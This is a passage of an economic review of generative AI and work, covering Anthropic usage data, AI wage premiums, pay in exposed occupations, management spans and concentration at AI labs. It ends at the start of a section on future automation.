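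The chat site is also a poor guide to what employers do, since 42 percent of its conversations in February 2026 were personal and another 12 percent were coursework. Businesses that build Claude into their own software use a separate service, the API, and Anthropic classified 77 percent of API use as automation in its September 2025 report. That share had dropped sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the drop to how Anthropic classifies workflows. Claude Code splits programming jobs into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately, so the drop may not mean that businesses automated less.

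In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 46 percent of this business traffic, and fixing software errors accounted for a tenth of the traffic. Office and administrative tasks, such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling, made up 13 percent, up three percentage points from August. Between November and February, the shares for sales outreach and automated trading at least doubled. Customer-service tasks such as billing problems are also common.

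A task can be labeled "automating" even if no employee lost it. For example, a firm may use Claude to write sales emails that nobody would have written before. Similarly, chatbots created new tasks for some Danish workers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles.

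The effect of automation on a job also depends on which tasks remain, so the same amount of automation can make one job more skilled and another less. Anthropic calculated what would be left of each job without the tasks people already give to Claude. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. These results are calculated from task lists, and researchers have not observed the changes in either job.

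### Feasible tasks and observed tasks

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic took their figures for actual use from the same logs. They count a feasible task as covered if enough people use Claude for it at work, and they give augmenting use half weight. They then average across the job's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

A job might have four equally long tasks, three of which AI could speed up. If people use Claude to automate the first and to assist with the second, but nobody uses it for the third, the job's observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4, or 37.5 percent.

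The half weight on augmenting use makes a large difference in computer and mathematical occupations, where 94 percent of tasks are feasible and observed exposure is 33 percent. People would be using Claude for 33 percent of the tasks if all the observed use were automated, and for 66 percent if it were all augmenting. The gap between feasible tasks and actual use is therefore between 28 and 61 percentage points.

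Observed exposure is highest for computer programmers, at 75 percent, followed by customer-service representatives. Data-entry clerks are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers are in jobs with no measurable AI use, such as cooks and lifeguards. Independent projections by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics show 0.6 percentage points less job growth between 2024 and 2034 for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. The feasibility scores alone have no such relation to the projections.

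Both the feasibility scores and the usage data go out of date quickly. The scores reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and current models can do a good deal more. Some tasks that scored zero may be feasible now, so the gap between feasibility and use could have widened even as use grew.

Anthropic is also studying its own product. It chooses the categories and uses Claude to answer questions about Claude's conversations, and it benefits if the public sees the product as widely useful and mostly collaborative. It publishes much of the data, but outsiders can't check the resulting labels against the original conversations. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company concedes that analyses published by AI labs "often answer the lab's questions". It let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude's use in 2026, though Anthropic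 collected the data.

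## What do AI skills pay, and what happens to other workers' pay?

Employers offer extra pay for AI skills, but the difference is usually below 10 percent among closely matched US jobs, well below the 62 percent that the consulting firm PwC reports. Most people whose jobs AI could do don't have these skills. In the United States, their pay has probably fallen behind other workers' pay since ChatGPT appeared, especially for new hires in junior positions. Estimates of how far behind it has fallen depend a good deal on the method.

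### Where the 62 percent comes from

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts the AI wage premium, the extra pay attached to jobs or workers with AI skills, at 61.9 percent in 2025, up from 57 percent in the previous edition. Within each of 16 sectors, PwC compares average pay in advertisements that ask for at least one AI skill with average pay in all other advertisements. PwC acknowledges that it doesn't control for education, experience or location. The comparison also doesn't control for occupation, even though PwC illustrates the premium with two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills.

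Imagine a sector that employs only engineers, who earn 100, and clerks, who earn 40. AI skills add nothing to anyone's pay. Engineers make up 80 percent of the advertisements that mention AI and 20 percent of the rest. The averages are then

AI advertisements: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88

Other advertisements: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52

PwC's method would give a premium of 69 percent (88/52 − 1), even though engineers earn the same with or without AI skills. If engineers' share of the AI advertisements then rose from 80 to 85 percent, the premium would rise to 75 percent. So the increase from 57 to 62 percent doesn't necessarily mean that AI skills became more valuable, particularly in a year when AI advertisements grew by 69 percent.

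The sector figures suggest this happens in practice. PwC's premium is 118 percent in consumer markets, where it probably compares data scientists with shop staff. It is 53 percent in financial services, where many of the other jobs also pay well.

### Comparing similar jobs

Much of the premium for AI skills disappears in a fairer comparison. In *Skills or Degree?*, Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2023, revised 2024) analyzed about 11 million UK job advertisements from 2018 to mid-2024. Those that asked for AI skills offered about 75 percent more than the average advertisement, close to PwC's figure. In a regression that also accounted for education, the premium was 23 percent. That is still higher than the premiums in the same data for a master's degree (about 13 percent) and a bachelor's (about 8 percent), according to the World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages,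 job quality*.

Even 23 percent may overstate how much the AI skill alone adds to pay. The AI advertisements listed 15 or 16 skills on average, compared with about five in the whole market. A job that requires three times as many skills is probably harder in other ways too. Only 31 percent of the AI advertisements stated pay.

Studies of US job advertisements compare more similar jobs and find smaller premiums. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market*, an early study by Azar, Alekseeva and colleagues, covers 2010 to 2019. According to Job Market Monitor's *AI skills* (2022), it found that advertisements requiring AI skills offered 11 percent more than others from the same firm and 5 percent more than others with the same job title.

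Koll and colleagues analyzed more recent data, from 53 million US job advertisements between 2020 and 2024. They separated skills for building AI tools from skills for using them, and held constant the firm, the occupation, the county and the number of skills listed. Advertisements offered about 9 percent more pay for building skills and about 4 percent more for using skills. When the researchers compared only advertisements from the same firm for the same occupation in the same county and year, these premiums fell to 6 and 1.4 percent. At the sample's average wage of $30.68 an hour, 1.4 percent is 43 cents an hour.

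| What the comparison holds constant | Place and period | AI wage premium |
|---|---|---|
| Sector (PwC) | 27 countries and territories, 2025 | 62% |
| Nothing (Bone and colleagues) | UK, 2018–2024 | about 75% |
| Education and other traits (Bone and colleagues) | UK, 2018–2024 | 23% |
| Firm (Job Market Monitor) | US, 2010–2019 | 11% |
| Job title (Job Market Monitor) | US, 2010–2019 | 5% |
| Firm, occupation, county, number of skills (Koll and colleagues) | US, 2020–2024 | 9% to build AI, 4% to use it |
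| The same, within one narrow job category (Koll and colleagues) | US, 2020–2024 | 6% to build AI, 1.4% to use it |

The closest comparison, within job titles, isn't always the most useful. It leaves out the whole gain when a clerk in the example learns machine learning, becomes an engineer and sees their pay rise from 40 to 100. The small figures measure only what an AI skill adds to pay in a job that someone could also do without it.

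### Will the premium last?

A skill can carry a wage premium because few people have it, because the people who have it are more capable in other ways, or because it makes them more productive. Employers pay much extra for a skill only when it is both useful and scarce. Typing, for example, earned little extra once most people could do it.

Several findings suggest that AI skills earn a premium because they are scarce. In the UK data, advertised pay for AI jobs dipped between early 2022 and mid-2023, when technology companies were laying people off and wanted fewer AI specialists. The premium was highest in occupations where demand for AI skills was strongest. Employers also seem to have struggled to fill these jobs, since the share of advertisements for AI jobs that mentioned a university degree fell by 15 percent between 2018 and 2023. Bone and colleagues cite a study of 962 skills in which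 a skill's premium fell as more workers offered it.

Some of the raw premium also comes from the employer rather than the skill. *The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* finds that firms with many AI vacancies pay more for their other vacancies too. *Are Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills a Reward or a Gamble?* (Pouliakas, Santangelo and Dupire, 2025) compares European programmers who write AI code with similar programmers who don't, and finds that the AI developers earn significantly more. More demanding jobs and more performance-related pay account for some of the difference, but a large part remains unexplained. That part could be the value of the skill, or it could be talent that surveys don't measure.

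To control for differences in talent, researchers showed 1,700 hiring professionals in the United States and the United Kingdom pairs of résumés that were identical except that one listed AI skills. The World Economic Forum article reports that candidates with AI skills were 8 to 15 percent more likely to get an interview, and that the effect was stronger if they had a certificate. The recruiters clearly valued AI skills, but they may have taken them as a sign of a quick learner, and a better chance of an interview doesn't necessarily mean higher pay.

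The pay premium for using AI tools will probably fade first. It is already small, the tools are getting easier to use, and many workers now use them. Learning to build AI systems takes much more time, so the premium for that skill should last longer, unless AI takes over more of that work too.

### Pay in the jobs AI can do

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) tested whether pay for all workers in an occupation grew more slowly after November 2022 if the occupation was more exposed to AI, using exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. They studied US industries that employ many office workers, such as information, finance and professional services.

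To measure pay for all staff, they used a government survey that runs through 2025 and compared occupations within the same industry and year. For new hires, they used Revelio's data through June 2026 and compared occupations within the same firm and year. Both comparisons control for how suitable an occupation is for remote work. The table shows how much pay changed in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to one at the 10th.

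| Measure of pay, after inflation | Latest year | Relative change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, all staff | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay stated in job advertisements | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wage, all new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting wage, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting wage, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting wage, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |

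For median wages in 2025, the regression coefficient for going from no exposure to full exposure is −0.083. The two percentiles are about 0.6 apart on the exposure scale, so the implied difference in median wages between them is e^(−0.083 × 0.6) − 1, or −4.9 percent.

A relative fall of 4.9 percent can happen without anyone taking a pay cut. If workers in the least exposed occupations got raises of 4 percent a year for three years and those in the most exposed got 2.3 percent, the gap would be about 4.9 percent. Workers in exposed jobs would still get a raise every year, which may be one reason this change has attracted less attention than layoffs.

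Starting wages fell for junior workers in every age group, and the largest estimated fall was for those over 40. In the employment evidence, by contrast, losses are concentrated among workers in their early twenties.

Starting wages fell by 10.8 percent overall, more than they fell at any of the three levels, and Azar and colleagues don't explain why. Weighted by each level's share of new positions, the three falls average only about 5 percent. The rest could come from a shift in hiring toward lower-paid levels, though that would be surprising, since Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI adopters hired fewer juniors. It could also come from differences between the samples, because Azar and colleagues estimated each level separately and left out top executives. In either case, 5 percent is the safer estimate of how much less a new hire earns at a given level.

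### How solid is the fall?

The result for the pay of all staff is the least certain. The study's standard errors imply that the true fall in 2025 was between about 1 and 9 percent. The estimate also depends on weights that count an occupation more heavily if its exposure is unusual for that broad type of work. Without these weights, the average fall since ChatGPT's release is a little over 1 percent.

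Azar and colleagues conclude that pay in exposed occupations has fallen before employment has, but their employment data are too imprecise to establish this. Their best estimate is an 11 percent relative fall in employment, with a range from a 28 percent fall to a 10 percent rise, so the study did not detect a loss of jobs but could easily have missed a large one.

The result for starting wages is stronger. Before 2023, these wages followed the same trend in more and less exposed occupations. Comparing jobs within the same firm and year removes the effect of high interest rates on the firm as a whole. When the economists compared the same occupation at the same firm in different cities, where the exact mix of jobs differed, the estimated effect nearly doubled. Differences in education and experience among the new hires explained almost none of the effect.

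As with young workers' employment, the later part of the fall in starting wages fits the timing of AI better than the early part does. Starting wages in exposed occupations were already about 4 percent lower in 2023. The gap was about the same in 2024, then grew to about 8 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in 2026.

### Fewer moves and more power for employers

People often get a raise by moving to another employer, or by making it clear that they could. After ChatGPT's release, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations who left their employer in a year fell by 3.0 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations. Direct moves between employers, where the worker started another job within 90 days, fell by 29 percent and accounted for 2.8 of those points. The share who left and did not find another job within 90 days hardly changed.

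Pay could plausibly fall this way without layoffs. If fewer firms are hiring accountants, an accountant who wants a raise has fewer outside offers to bargain with, so the employer can offer less without losing them. But moves declined much more broadly than pay. Senior workers also moved less, yet their starting wages did not clearly fall.

Azar and colleagues also tested directly whether employers had gained power over pay. They estimated the separation elasticity, which is the percentage by which a worker's chance of leaving falls when pay rises by one percent. A firm might raise pay in a job because people keep leaving it, which would hide the effect of pay on leaving. The economists therefore used the part of each wage that reflects how well the firm pays in other occupations.

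A low elasticity means that a firm can pay less and still keep most of its staff. In a standard model, the gap between the value of a worker's output and their wage, as a share of the wage, is

gap = 1 / (2 × separation elasticity)

The formula includes the 2 because higher pay also attracts recruits, and the model assumes that pay affects recruiting as strongly as it affects leaving. The last column of the table applies the formula to a worker whose output is worth $100.

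| | Separation elasticity, before and after ChatGPT | Gap as a share of the wage | Implied pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 1.9, then 1.4 | 27%, then 37% | $79, then $73 |
| Most exposed fifth | 5.2, then 2.9 | 10%, then 17% | $91, then $85 |

Azar and colleagues stress that the gap grew by 75 percent for the most exposed workers, compared with 38 percent for the least exposed. But the most exposed workers' gap started from a much lower level. By this formula, greater employer power would have cut pay by about 6 percent in the most exposed fifth and 7 percent in the least exposed, so it can't explain why pay in exposed jobs fell behind. A weaker job market for everyone after 2022 would produce much the same table.

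Azar and colleagues treat this calculation as an illustration, not a measurement of what workers produce. The fall in moves between employers is better evidence because it was clearly larger in exposed occupations. It shows that outside options got worse for workers in those occupations, but not why. Employers may need less of their work, have become choosier, or be hiring from a pool of people who find it hard to switch to less exposed jobs.

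### Why do other studies find little change in pay?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay in ADP payroll data, and in Denmark Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out an average effect of chatbots on earnings larger than 2 percent. These results conflict with a fall in starting wages less than they seem to.

First, most employees in any year are not new hires. Suppose a fifth of the staff in exposed jobs are replaced each year, the new hires start on wages about 4 percent lower in 2023 and 2024 and about 8 percent lower in 2025, and everyone else's raises stay the same. Average pay would be only about 3 percent lower by the end of 2025. That drop could easily go undetected in a study of all employees, especially one that ended earlier.

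This explanation doesn't fit every year. By 2024, the median wage of all staff had fallen by 6.7 percent, while starting wages had fallen by about 4 percent. If the fall came only through new hires, the median for all staff should have fallen less than starting wages. The two sources cover different samples and the estimates are imprecise, so the discrepancy may be chance, but it is another reason not to rely heavily on the figures for all staff.

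Another possible problem is that Revelio estimates most starting wages. It bases the estimates on job advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and a household survey, together with the job's title, firm, location and seniority. A change in job titles could therefore look like a change in pay. But the pay that employers state in their own advertisements also fell, by 8.7 percent, so the estimation method can't account for the whole decline. However, Koll and colleagues note that far more advertisements now state pay, probably because of new state laws, and the employers who had to start doing so may differ from those who always did.

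The Danish study also compares workplaces by AI adoption instead of occupations by exposure, which matters more for pay than for employment. Adopters and non-adopters hire accountants from the same pool. If adopters need fewer of them, accountants' pay should fall at both kinds of firm, and comparing the two will show no effect. This is the missing intercept again, and it could also help explain why Chequer and colleagues found relative wage gains for exposed workers at firms that adopted AI, although those firms were mostly using older kinds of AI.

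Azar and colleagues have no direct measure of AI adoption. Their closest proxy is whether any worker in a given occupation, firm and city lists a generative AI skill on their online profile. Where someone did, exposure to AI reduced starting wages by more than twice as much as where nobody did. This difference may reflect firm size rather than use of AI, because a large group of workers is more likely to include at least one person with such a skill, and the fall in pay was also more than twice as large at firms with over 250 employees as at those with under 50.

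In the same profiles, new hires who listed generative AI skills started on 8 to 9 percent higher pay than others in the same occupation, firm and city. But in groups where the share of workers with such skills was 10 percentage points higher, starting wages were about 1.2 percent lower. One person can gain by learning to use AI while the going rate for the job falls. These are correlations, though, and few groups have close to 10 percent of workers listing such skills.

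### Who gains and who loses

Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt (2025), in *AI in Demand*, linked German job advertisements to administrative records of individual workers' earnings from 2017 to 2023. They measured how demand for AI skills changed in each worker's occupation and region, and used national trends in demand to remove the influence of local conditions. Rising demand for AI skills had no clear effect on earnings on average, though this average can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

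When the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills doubled, workers in the most complex jobs, about 16 percent of full-time staff, earned 0.65 percent more, or €403 a year. Other workers lost up to 0.3 percent. The differences between income groups were much larger. The lowest-paid tenth lost 3.9 percent of their earnings and worked eight fewer days a year, while better-paid groups gained up to 2.5 percent. Eight days is about 2 percent of a year, so much of the lowest-paid group's loss probably came from working less rather than from lower pay rates. Storm and colleagues regard the results by income as only suggestive, and nearly all of their data predate the wide use of generative AI.

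PwC reports a similar split in advertised pay across countries. It separates jobs such as recruiting, in which AI takes over the simpler tasks, from jobs such as managing inventory, in which AI takes over the expert ones. Between 2021 and 2025, average advertised pay rose by 37 percent in the first group and 26 percent in the second. The gap fits Autor's argument about expertise, but these are again simple averages, and the comparison starts more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

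Another PwC figure seems to contradict the fall in exposed workers' pay. Staff costs per employee grew by 24 percent between 2018 and 2025 at companies in the most exposed industries, compared with 17 percent in the least exposed. A change in the mix of staff could also produce this. If a firm has 50 juniors earning 40 and 50 seniors earning 100, and the number of juniors falls to 40 because it stops replacing those who leave, average pay rises from 70 to 73, or almost 5 percent, even though nobody gets a raise.

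*The relationship between Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure and return to education* (2025) finds that people in more exposed occupations across Europe generally earn higher wages, especially if they are highly skilled. This finding describes pay levels, not recent changes in pay. In the American data, the people losing ground are mostly entry-level workers in these well-paid occupations.

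## Is control of the work passing to fewer people?

Managers in the United States have larger teams than they did a few years ago, and companies that invest in AI tend to have slightly fewer managers per employee. AI may be one reason, but companies were removing layers of management long before generative AI existed. Managers with larger teams also don't always control more of the work.

Control could become concentrated in fewer people within each firm, or in a few firms. Within a firm, fewer managers or experts might direct more output. Each would then usually have a wider span of control, meaning they would supervise or support more people. A few firms might also employ most of the people who know how to build and direct AI, and receive most of the gains from using it.

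### How many people can one expert support?

Most of the theory comes from a model of "knowledge hierarchies" that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000. In the model, workers deal with common problems and pass the ones they can't solve to an expert. This saves money because only the experts need to learn how to solve rare problems, but each expert has limited time.

Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and gets stuck on 40 percent of them, and an expert needs 0.1 of a period to answer each question. One expert can then support

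1 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 25 workers.

If AI halves the questions, the span doubles to 50, and a firm with 100 workers needs two experts instead of four. But AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers. If the expert must check AI's answers on 60 percent of problems, at 0.05 of a period each, each worker takes up 0.02 of the expert's period with questions and 0.03 with checks. The span falls to 1/0.05 = 20, and the firm needs five experts, one more than before AI. In this example, AI widens the span only if checking an answer takes less than a third as long as answering a question.

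| | Expert's time per worker | Span | Share of problems that reach an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.04 | 25 | 40% |
| AI halves the questions | 0.02 | 50 | 20% |
| The expert also checks AI's answers | 0.05 | 20 | 80% |

The last column shows why the span is a poor measure of control. An expert with 25 workers and an expert with 50 each answer ten questions per period, and most of their teams' problems never reach them. An expert with 20 workers has a smaller team but sees four out of five of its problems.

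Checking also limits how wide spans can get. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), a model of how AI changes management, some decisions always need a person, and the time those decisions take limits the span. In the example, the checks alone take 0.03 of a period per worker, so an expert could support at most 33 people even if none of them ever asked a question.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs (2025) extended this theory to a whole economy. In their model, the effect depends on whether AI can work alone or can only advise people. If it can work alone, somebody still has to solve the problems it can't, so the most knowledgeable people become more valuable. If it can only advise, it does part of the expert's job for any worker who asks, so it mainly helps people who know less.

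### Why spans might narrow before they widen

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's model to include AI's mistakes and compares four ways a firm can use AI.

| What AI does | Example | Knowledge the firm wants from junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Performs workers' tasks | A coding agent | More |
| Helps workers with their tasks | Design software for people who aren't designers | Less |
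| Answers workers' questions in place of an expert | A consulting firm's internal chatbot | Less |
| Helps experts answer faster | A tool that finds and summarizes the firm's past work | Less |

In all four cases the span first narrows and then widens as AI improves. For example, a firm with 100 workers and four experts might use AI to perform tasks. At first AI does a quarter of the routine work, which the workers could do without help, so the number of hard questions stays the same. The firm now has 75 workers but still needs all four experts, and the span falls from 25 workers per expert to about 19. Later, better AI and more knowledgeable workers halve the number of hard questions, so the firm needs only two experts and the span rises to about 38.

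In the other three cases, spans narrow at first because the firm hires less knowledgeable people, who ask more questions. If new workers get stuck on 50 percent of their problems instead of 40, an expert can support only 20 of them. The span widens once AI saves more of the experts' time than the extra questions take.

The model would explain why firms that adopted generative AI cut junior jobs while senior employment held steady. But Xu and colleagues wrote it to explain those findings, so the match is not an independent test. It also doesn't give a date for the turning point. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out that this kind of model doesn't imply that every firm will become flatter.

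Some evidence on entry-level jobs fits the first row of the table. PwC's *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026) reports that the US entry-level jobs most exposed to AI are seven times as likely to require skills traditionally expected of senior workers, such as leadership. Openings for these jobs have grown by 35 percent since 2019, while other entry-level openings have fallen by 10 percent. But Hosseini and Lichtinger found no such shift at firms that adopted AI, and PwC's comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

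### Firms that invested in AI in the 2010s

*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of AI and hierarchy. It covers US public companies outside the technology industry from 2010 to 2018. The researchers used the same résumé data as in their study of firm growth to track each company's share of AI specialists and the seniority of its staff. Nearly 70 percent of employees managed nobody, 20 percent were team leaders or middle managers, and 11 percent were senior managers.

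At companies where the share of AI specialists grew by one standard deviation more, the share of non-managers rose by 1.6 percentage points, and the other two groups each shrank by about 0.8 points. An average company would go from about 2.2 non-managers per manager to 2.4. This change is small, but the average company's share of non-managers rose by only 0.18 points over those eight years.

The same companies moved toward more educated and more technical staff. The share of employees without a college degree fell by about 7 percentage points, while the share whose highest qualification was a college degree rose by 3.7 points and the share with a master's degree rose by 2.9. The share with science, technology, engineering or mathematics degrees rose by 1.9 points, and the share with social science degrees fell by 1.1. Leaving out the new AI specialists gives similar results, so they don't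 explain these changes.

Babina and colleagues still found flattening after controlling for sales growth, which matters because fast-growing companies might hire more non-managers whether or not they use AI. They also found it when they predicted each company's AI investment from its earlier ties to universities, much as Hampole and colleagues did.

Babina and colleagues call non-managers "junior", including experienced specialists. If a company replaces a beginner and a team leader with two senior engineers, its staff becomes more junior by this definition but less junior by Hosseini and Lichtinger's narrower one. So the growth in "junior" staff in the 2010s doesn't conflict with the later fall in entry-level jobs.

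Babina and colleagues think managers became less necessary because AI helped other employees make predictions and decisions themselves. If so, control passed to more people, though most of them were highly educated. But the study didn't measure who made decisions. Babina and colleagues also cite research by Bloom and co-authors on earlier technologies, in which information technology let workers handle more problems themselves, while communication technology reduced their autonomy. Generative AI could plausibly have both effects.

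Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, studied a later period, 2016 to 2023, and counted layers of management instead of managers. They inferred each company's layers from how people moved between jobs. If many analysts become team leaders and few team leaders become analysts, team leaders probably belong to a higher layer. Companies had fewer layers after they began advertising more jobs that required AI skills.

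This result is significant only at the 10 percent level. If AI had no effect, a result at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in ten. The estimated number of layers also depends heavily on the method. Ewens and Giroud estimated an average of ten layers in one version of the study and six in a revised version, but in both versions companies became flatter after adopting AI. Nearly all the data predate the wide use of generative AI.

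### Larger teams and fewer managers

More recent data show larger teams but provide little evidence of why they grew. In Gallup surveys reported in Harter's *Span of Control*, the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024. The average has grown by nearly half since 2013. Yet the median manager still has only five or six direct reports, because the recent growth came largely from a rise of two percentage points in the share of teams with 25 or more people. If two in every hundred managers went from a team of six to a team of 50, the average would rise by 0.9 with no change for the other 98.

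Supervision is therefore already fairly concentrated. The 13 percent of managers with at least 25 direct reports probably supervise close to half of all staff in the survey, judging by the midpoints of Gallup's ranges for the smaller teams.

Small firms show a larger change. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports that 8,500 small businesses that use the payroll company Gusto had nearly six non-managers per manager, up from just over three in 2019. Many of these businesses didn't replace managers who left, and instead gave their teams to the remaining managers.

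Some companies explicitly link such cuts to AI. The internet company Cloudflare dismissed about 20 percent of its workforce while reporting record revenue, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said most of those dismissed were "measurers", such as middle managers, auditors and finance staff. Meta set up an AI engineering unit with 50 employees per manager, according to *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), which describes the Cloudflare cuts, concludes that AI-driven flattening is still far from mainstream. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which 41 percent of employees said their company had cut management layers in the previous year. Too few firms have reorganized their work around AI for it to be the main cause of such widespread cuts.

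Firms also had other reasons to cut managers:

- Hiring of managers slowed before ChatGPT. Advertisements for middle managers peaked in April 2022 and were about 42 percent lower in late 2025, according to Quartz. Other office jobs followed a similar path as interest rates rose.
- Ordinary software can do some of a manager's work. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* finds that firms hired fewer managers per non-manager after they adopted tools for organizing shared work.
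- Competition matters too. Ewens and Giroud find flatter hierarchies at companies that face stronger threats from rivals.

Job titles make the trend harder to measure. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* describes a Washington Post analysis of census data in which the number of frontline supervisors has fallen since about 2000, while white-collar management jobs have kept growing. This is partly because employers now call many supervisors "managers".

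A span can also widen because managers do less work of their own. In Gallup's data, the median manager spends 40 percent of their time on tasks other than managing. At that rate, the expert in the earlier example would have 0.6 of a period for questions and could support 15 workers instead of 25. If AI took over the expert's other tasks, the span could rise to 25 even if the workers needed as much help as before.

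Executives expect further cuts below their own level. In a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 38 percent expected AI to reduce the number of middle managers and 4 percent expected it to reduce the number of top executives (Tilo, 2026, *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*). Cutting middle managers could move decisions up to executives or down to staff. Many of the same leaders favored sharing leadership more widely, so they don't necessarily plan to centralize it.

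### Are AI staff and gains gathering in a few firms?

AI specialists are unevenly spread across industries. PwC puts the share of AI jobs at 11 percent in technology, media and telecommunications, 6 percent in professional services and less than 1 percent in health.

This concentration seems to have reinforced itself in the 2010s. Babina and colleagues found that companies whose workers held more doctorates and technical degrees in 2010 later invested more in AI, and that companies that invested more then hired more people with advanced degrees. The share of such people in the whole workforce hardly changed, so the companies investing in AI probably attracted them from other firms.

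Productivity gains also appear to be concentrated in a minority of companies, according to PwC's figures. Output per worker grew by 34 percent between 2018 and 2025 at companies in the industries most exposed to AI, compared with 24 percent in the least exposed. The top fifth of companies in the most exposed industries averaged 163 percent. If these are simple averages, the other four-fifths averaged only about 2 percent ((34 − 0.2 × 163)/0.8 ≈ 2).

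Those numbers are weak evidence about AI. If PwC ranked companies by productivity growth, as its label "super-star" suggests, the top fifth would be far above average in any industry, with or without AI. A better test would compare them with the top fifth of the least exposed companies, but PwC's announcement doesn't include that figure. PwC also sorts companies by their exposure to AI, not by their use of it.

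The number of specialists a firm employs is also becoming a worse guide to whether it benefits, because firms can now subscribe to a capable model. Among the firms that Kharazian and colleagues studied, those that spent the most on AI per employee were small, with 27 staff on average. However, only a few companies develop the models.

### AI laboratories

AI laboratories are the most advanced case, because their staff can use new models first and much of their work is programming. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work. In September, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision.

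Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees during 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, and to roughly 5,000 by June 2026, according to *The first frontier lab files* in the newsletter Mentat. These figures don't show how many of the new staff are engineers or how fast the company grew after Claude took over most of the coding. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that a company where Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs just as many software engineers, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* reports.

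More people therefore direct the work at Anthropic than before, and each is responsible for more output. The Decoder reports that the company's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before it introduced coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, raised their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

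If the productivity gain were fourfold, Anthropic would need four times as many engineers to do the same work without Claude. Control of the work has become concentrated compared with that hypothetical workforce, but not compared with the company's own past.

Engineers may also have less control over each piece of code. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' new code would need eight hours to read eight times as much. They must read faster, skip some of it or let Claude review some of it. If they skip code or leave it to Claude, they are still responsible for the result, but AI makes more of the decisions.

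Anthropic is an unusual firm. Demand for its product has grown so fast that it could use both more AI and more staff, like the firm with very elastic demand in the first section. It also has little need to save on wages, with $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Most firms have slower sales growth and much less money. Klarna, which also used AI heavily, halved its staff while its revenue doubled.

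The laboratories are better evidence of concentration between firms, because a small workforce builds a system that does part of the work at many other companies. Mentat notes that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion, while Anthropic reached similar revenue with about 5,000. Mentat probably annualized Anthropic's recent sales, because *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a lower figure from the filing. Even at $16.3 billion, Anthropic's revenue per employee would be about $3.3 million, compared with $0.9 million at Google.

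### Does AI spread expertise instead?

AI could also let less skilled people do work that once required an expert. In most workplace experiments, inexperienced workers gain the most from AI. In Xu and colleagues' model, three of the four uses of AI lead firms to hire people who know less. Danish chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation.

Directing AI is already common, at least among people who program. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. All of them were giving instructions to an AI agent, although many were probably professional programmers already.

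The hiring data fit this view less well. If firms were using AI to let beginners do expert work, they should be hiring more beginners, but junior hiring has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. PwC finds that openings have grown twice as fast in jobs where AI takes over the simpler tasks as in jobs where it takes over the expert tasks. Openings can differ between occupations for many reasons, but so far employers seem to value AI more as a tool for experts than as a replacement for expertise.

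Spreading expertise also doesn't necessarily spread control. In Lichtenberg's article, Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, gives the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets became much less valuable with satellite navigation. A newcomer can now do the job, but the software chooses the route.

Fewer entry-level jobs could concentrate control later, even if no firm intends it. Today's senior lawyers and engineers learned to recognize bad work partly by doing simple tasks as beginners. Max Martina, a leadership consultant quoted by Goldman, thinks the greatest risk is a shortage of experienced leaders and experts in ten years. If AI's output still needs checking then, fewer people will be able to check it.

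## What can today's changes tell us about where automation is heading?

Employers are hiring fewer beginners for jobs that AI can do, but this trend may be a poor guide to the future. Most of the data come from years when AI could finish only short tasks on its own, and either larger cuts or a rebound could follow.

### Most of the data are older than the agents

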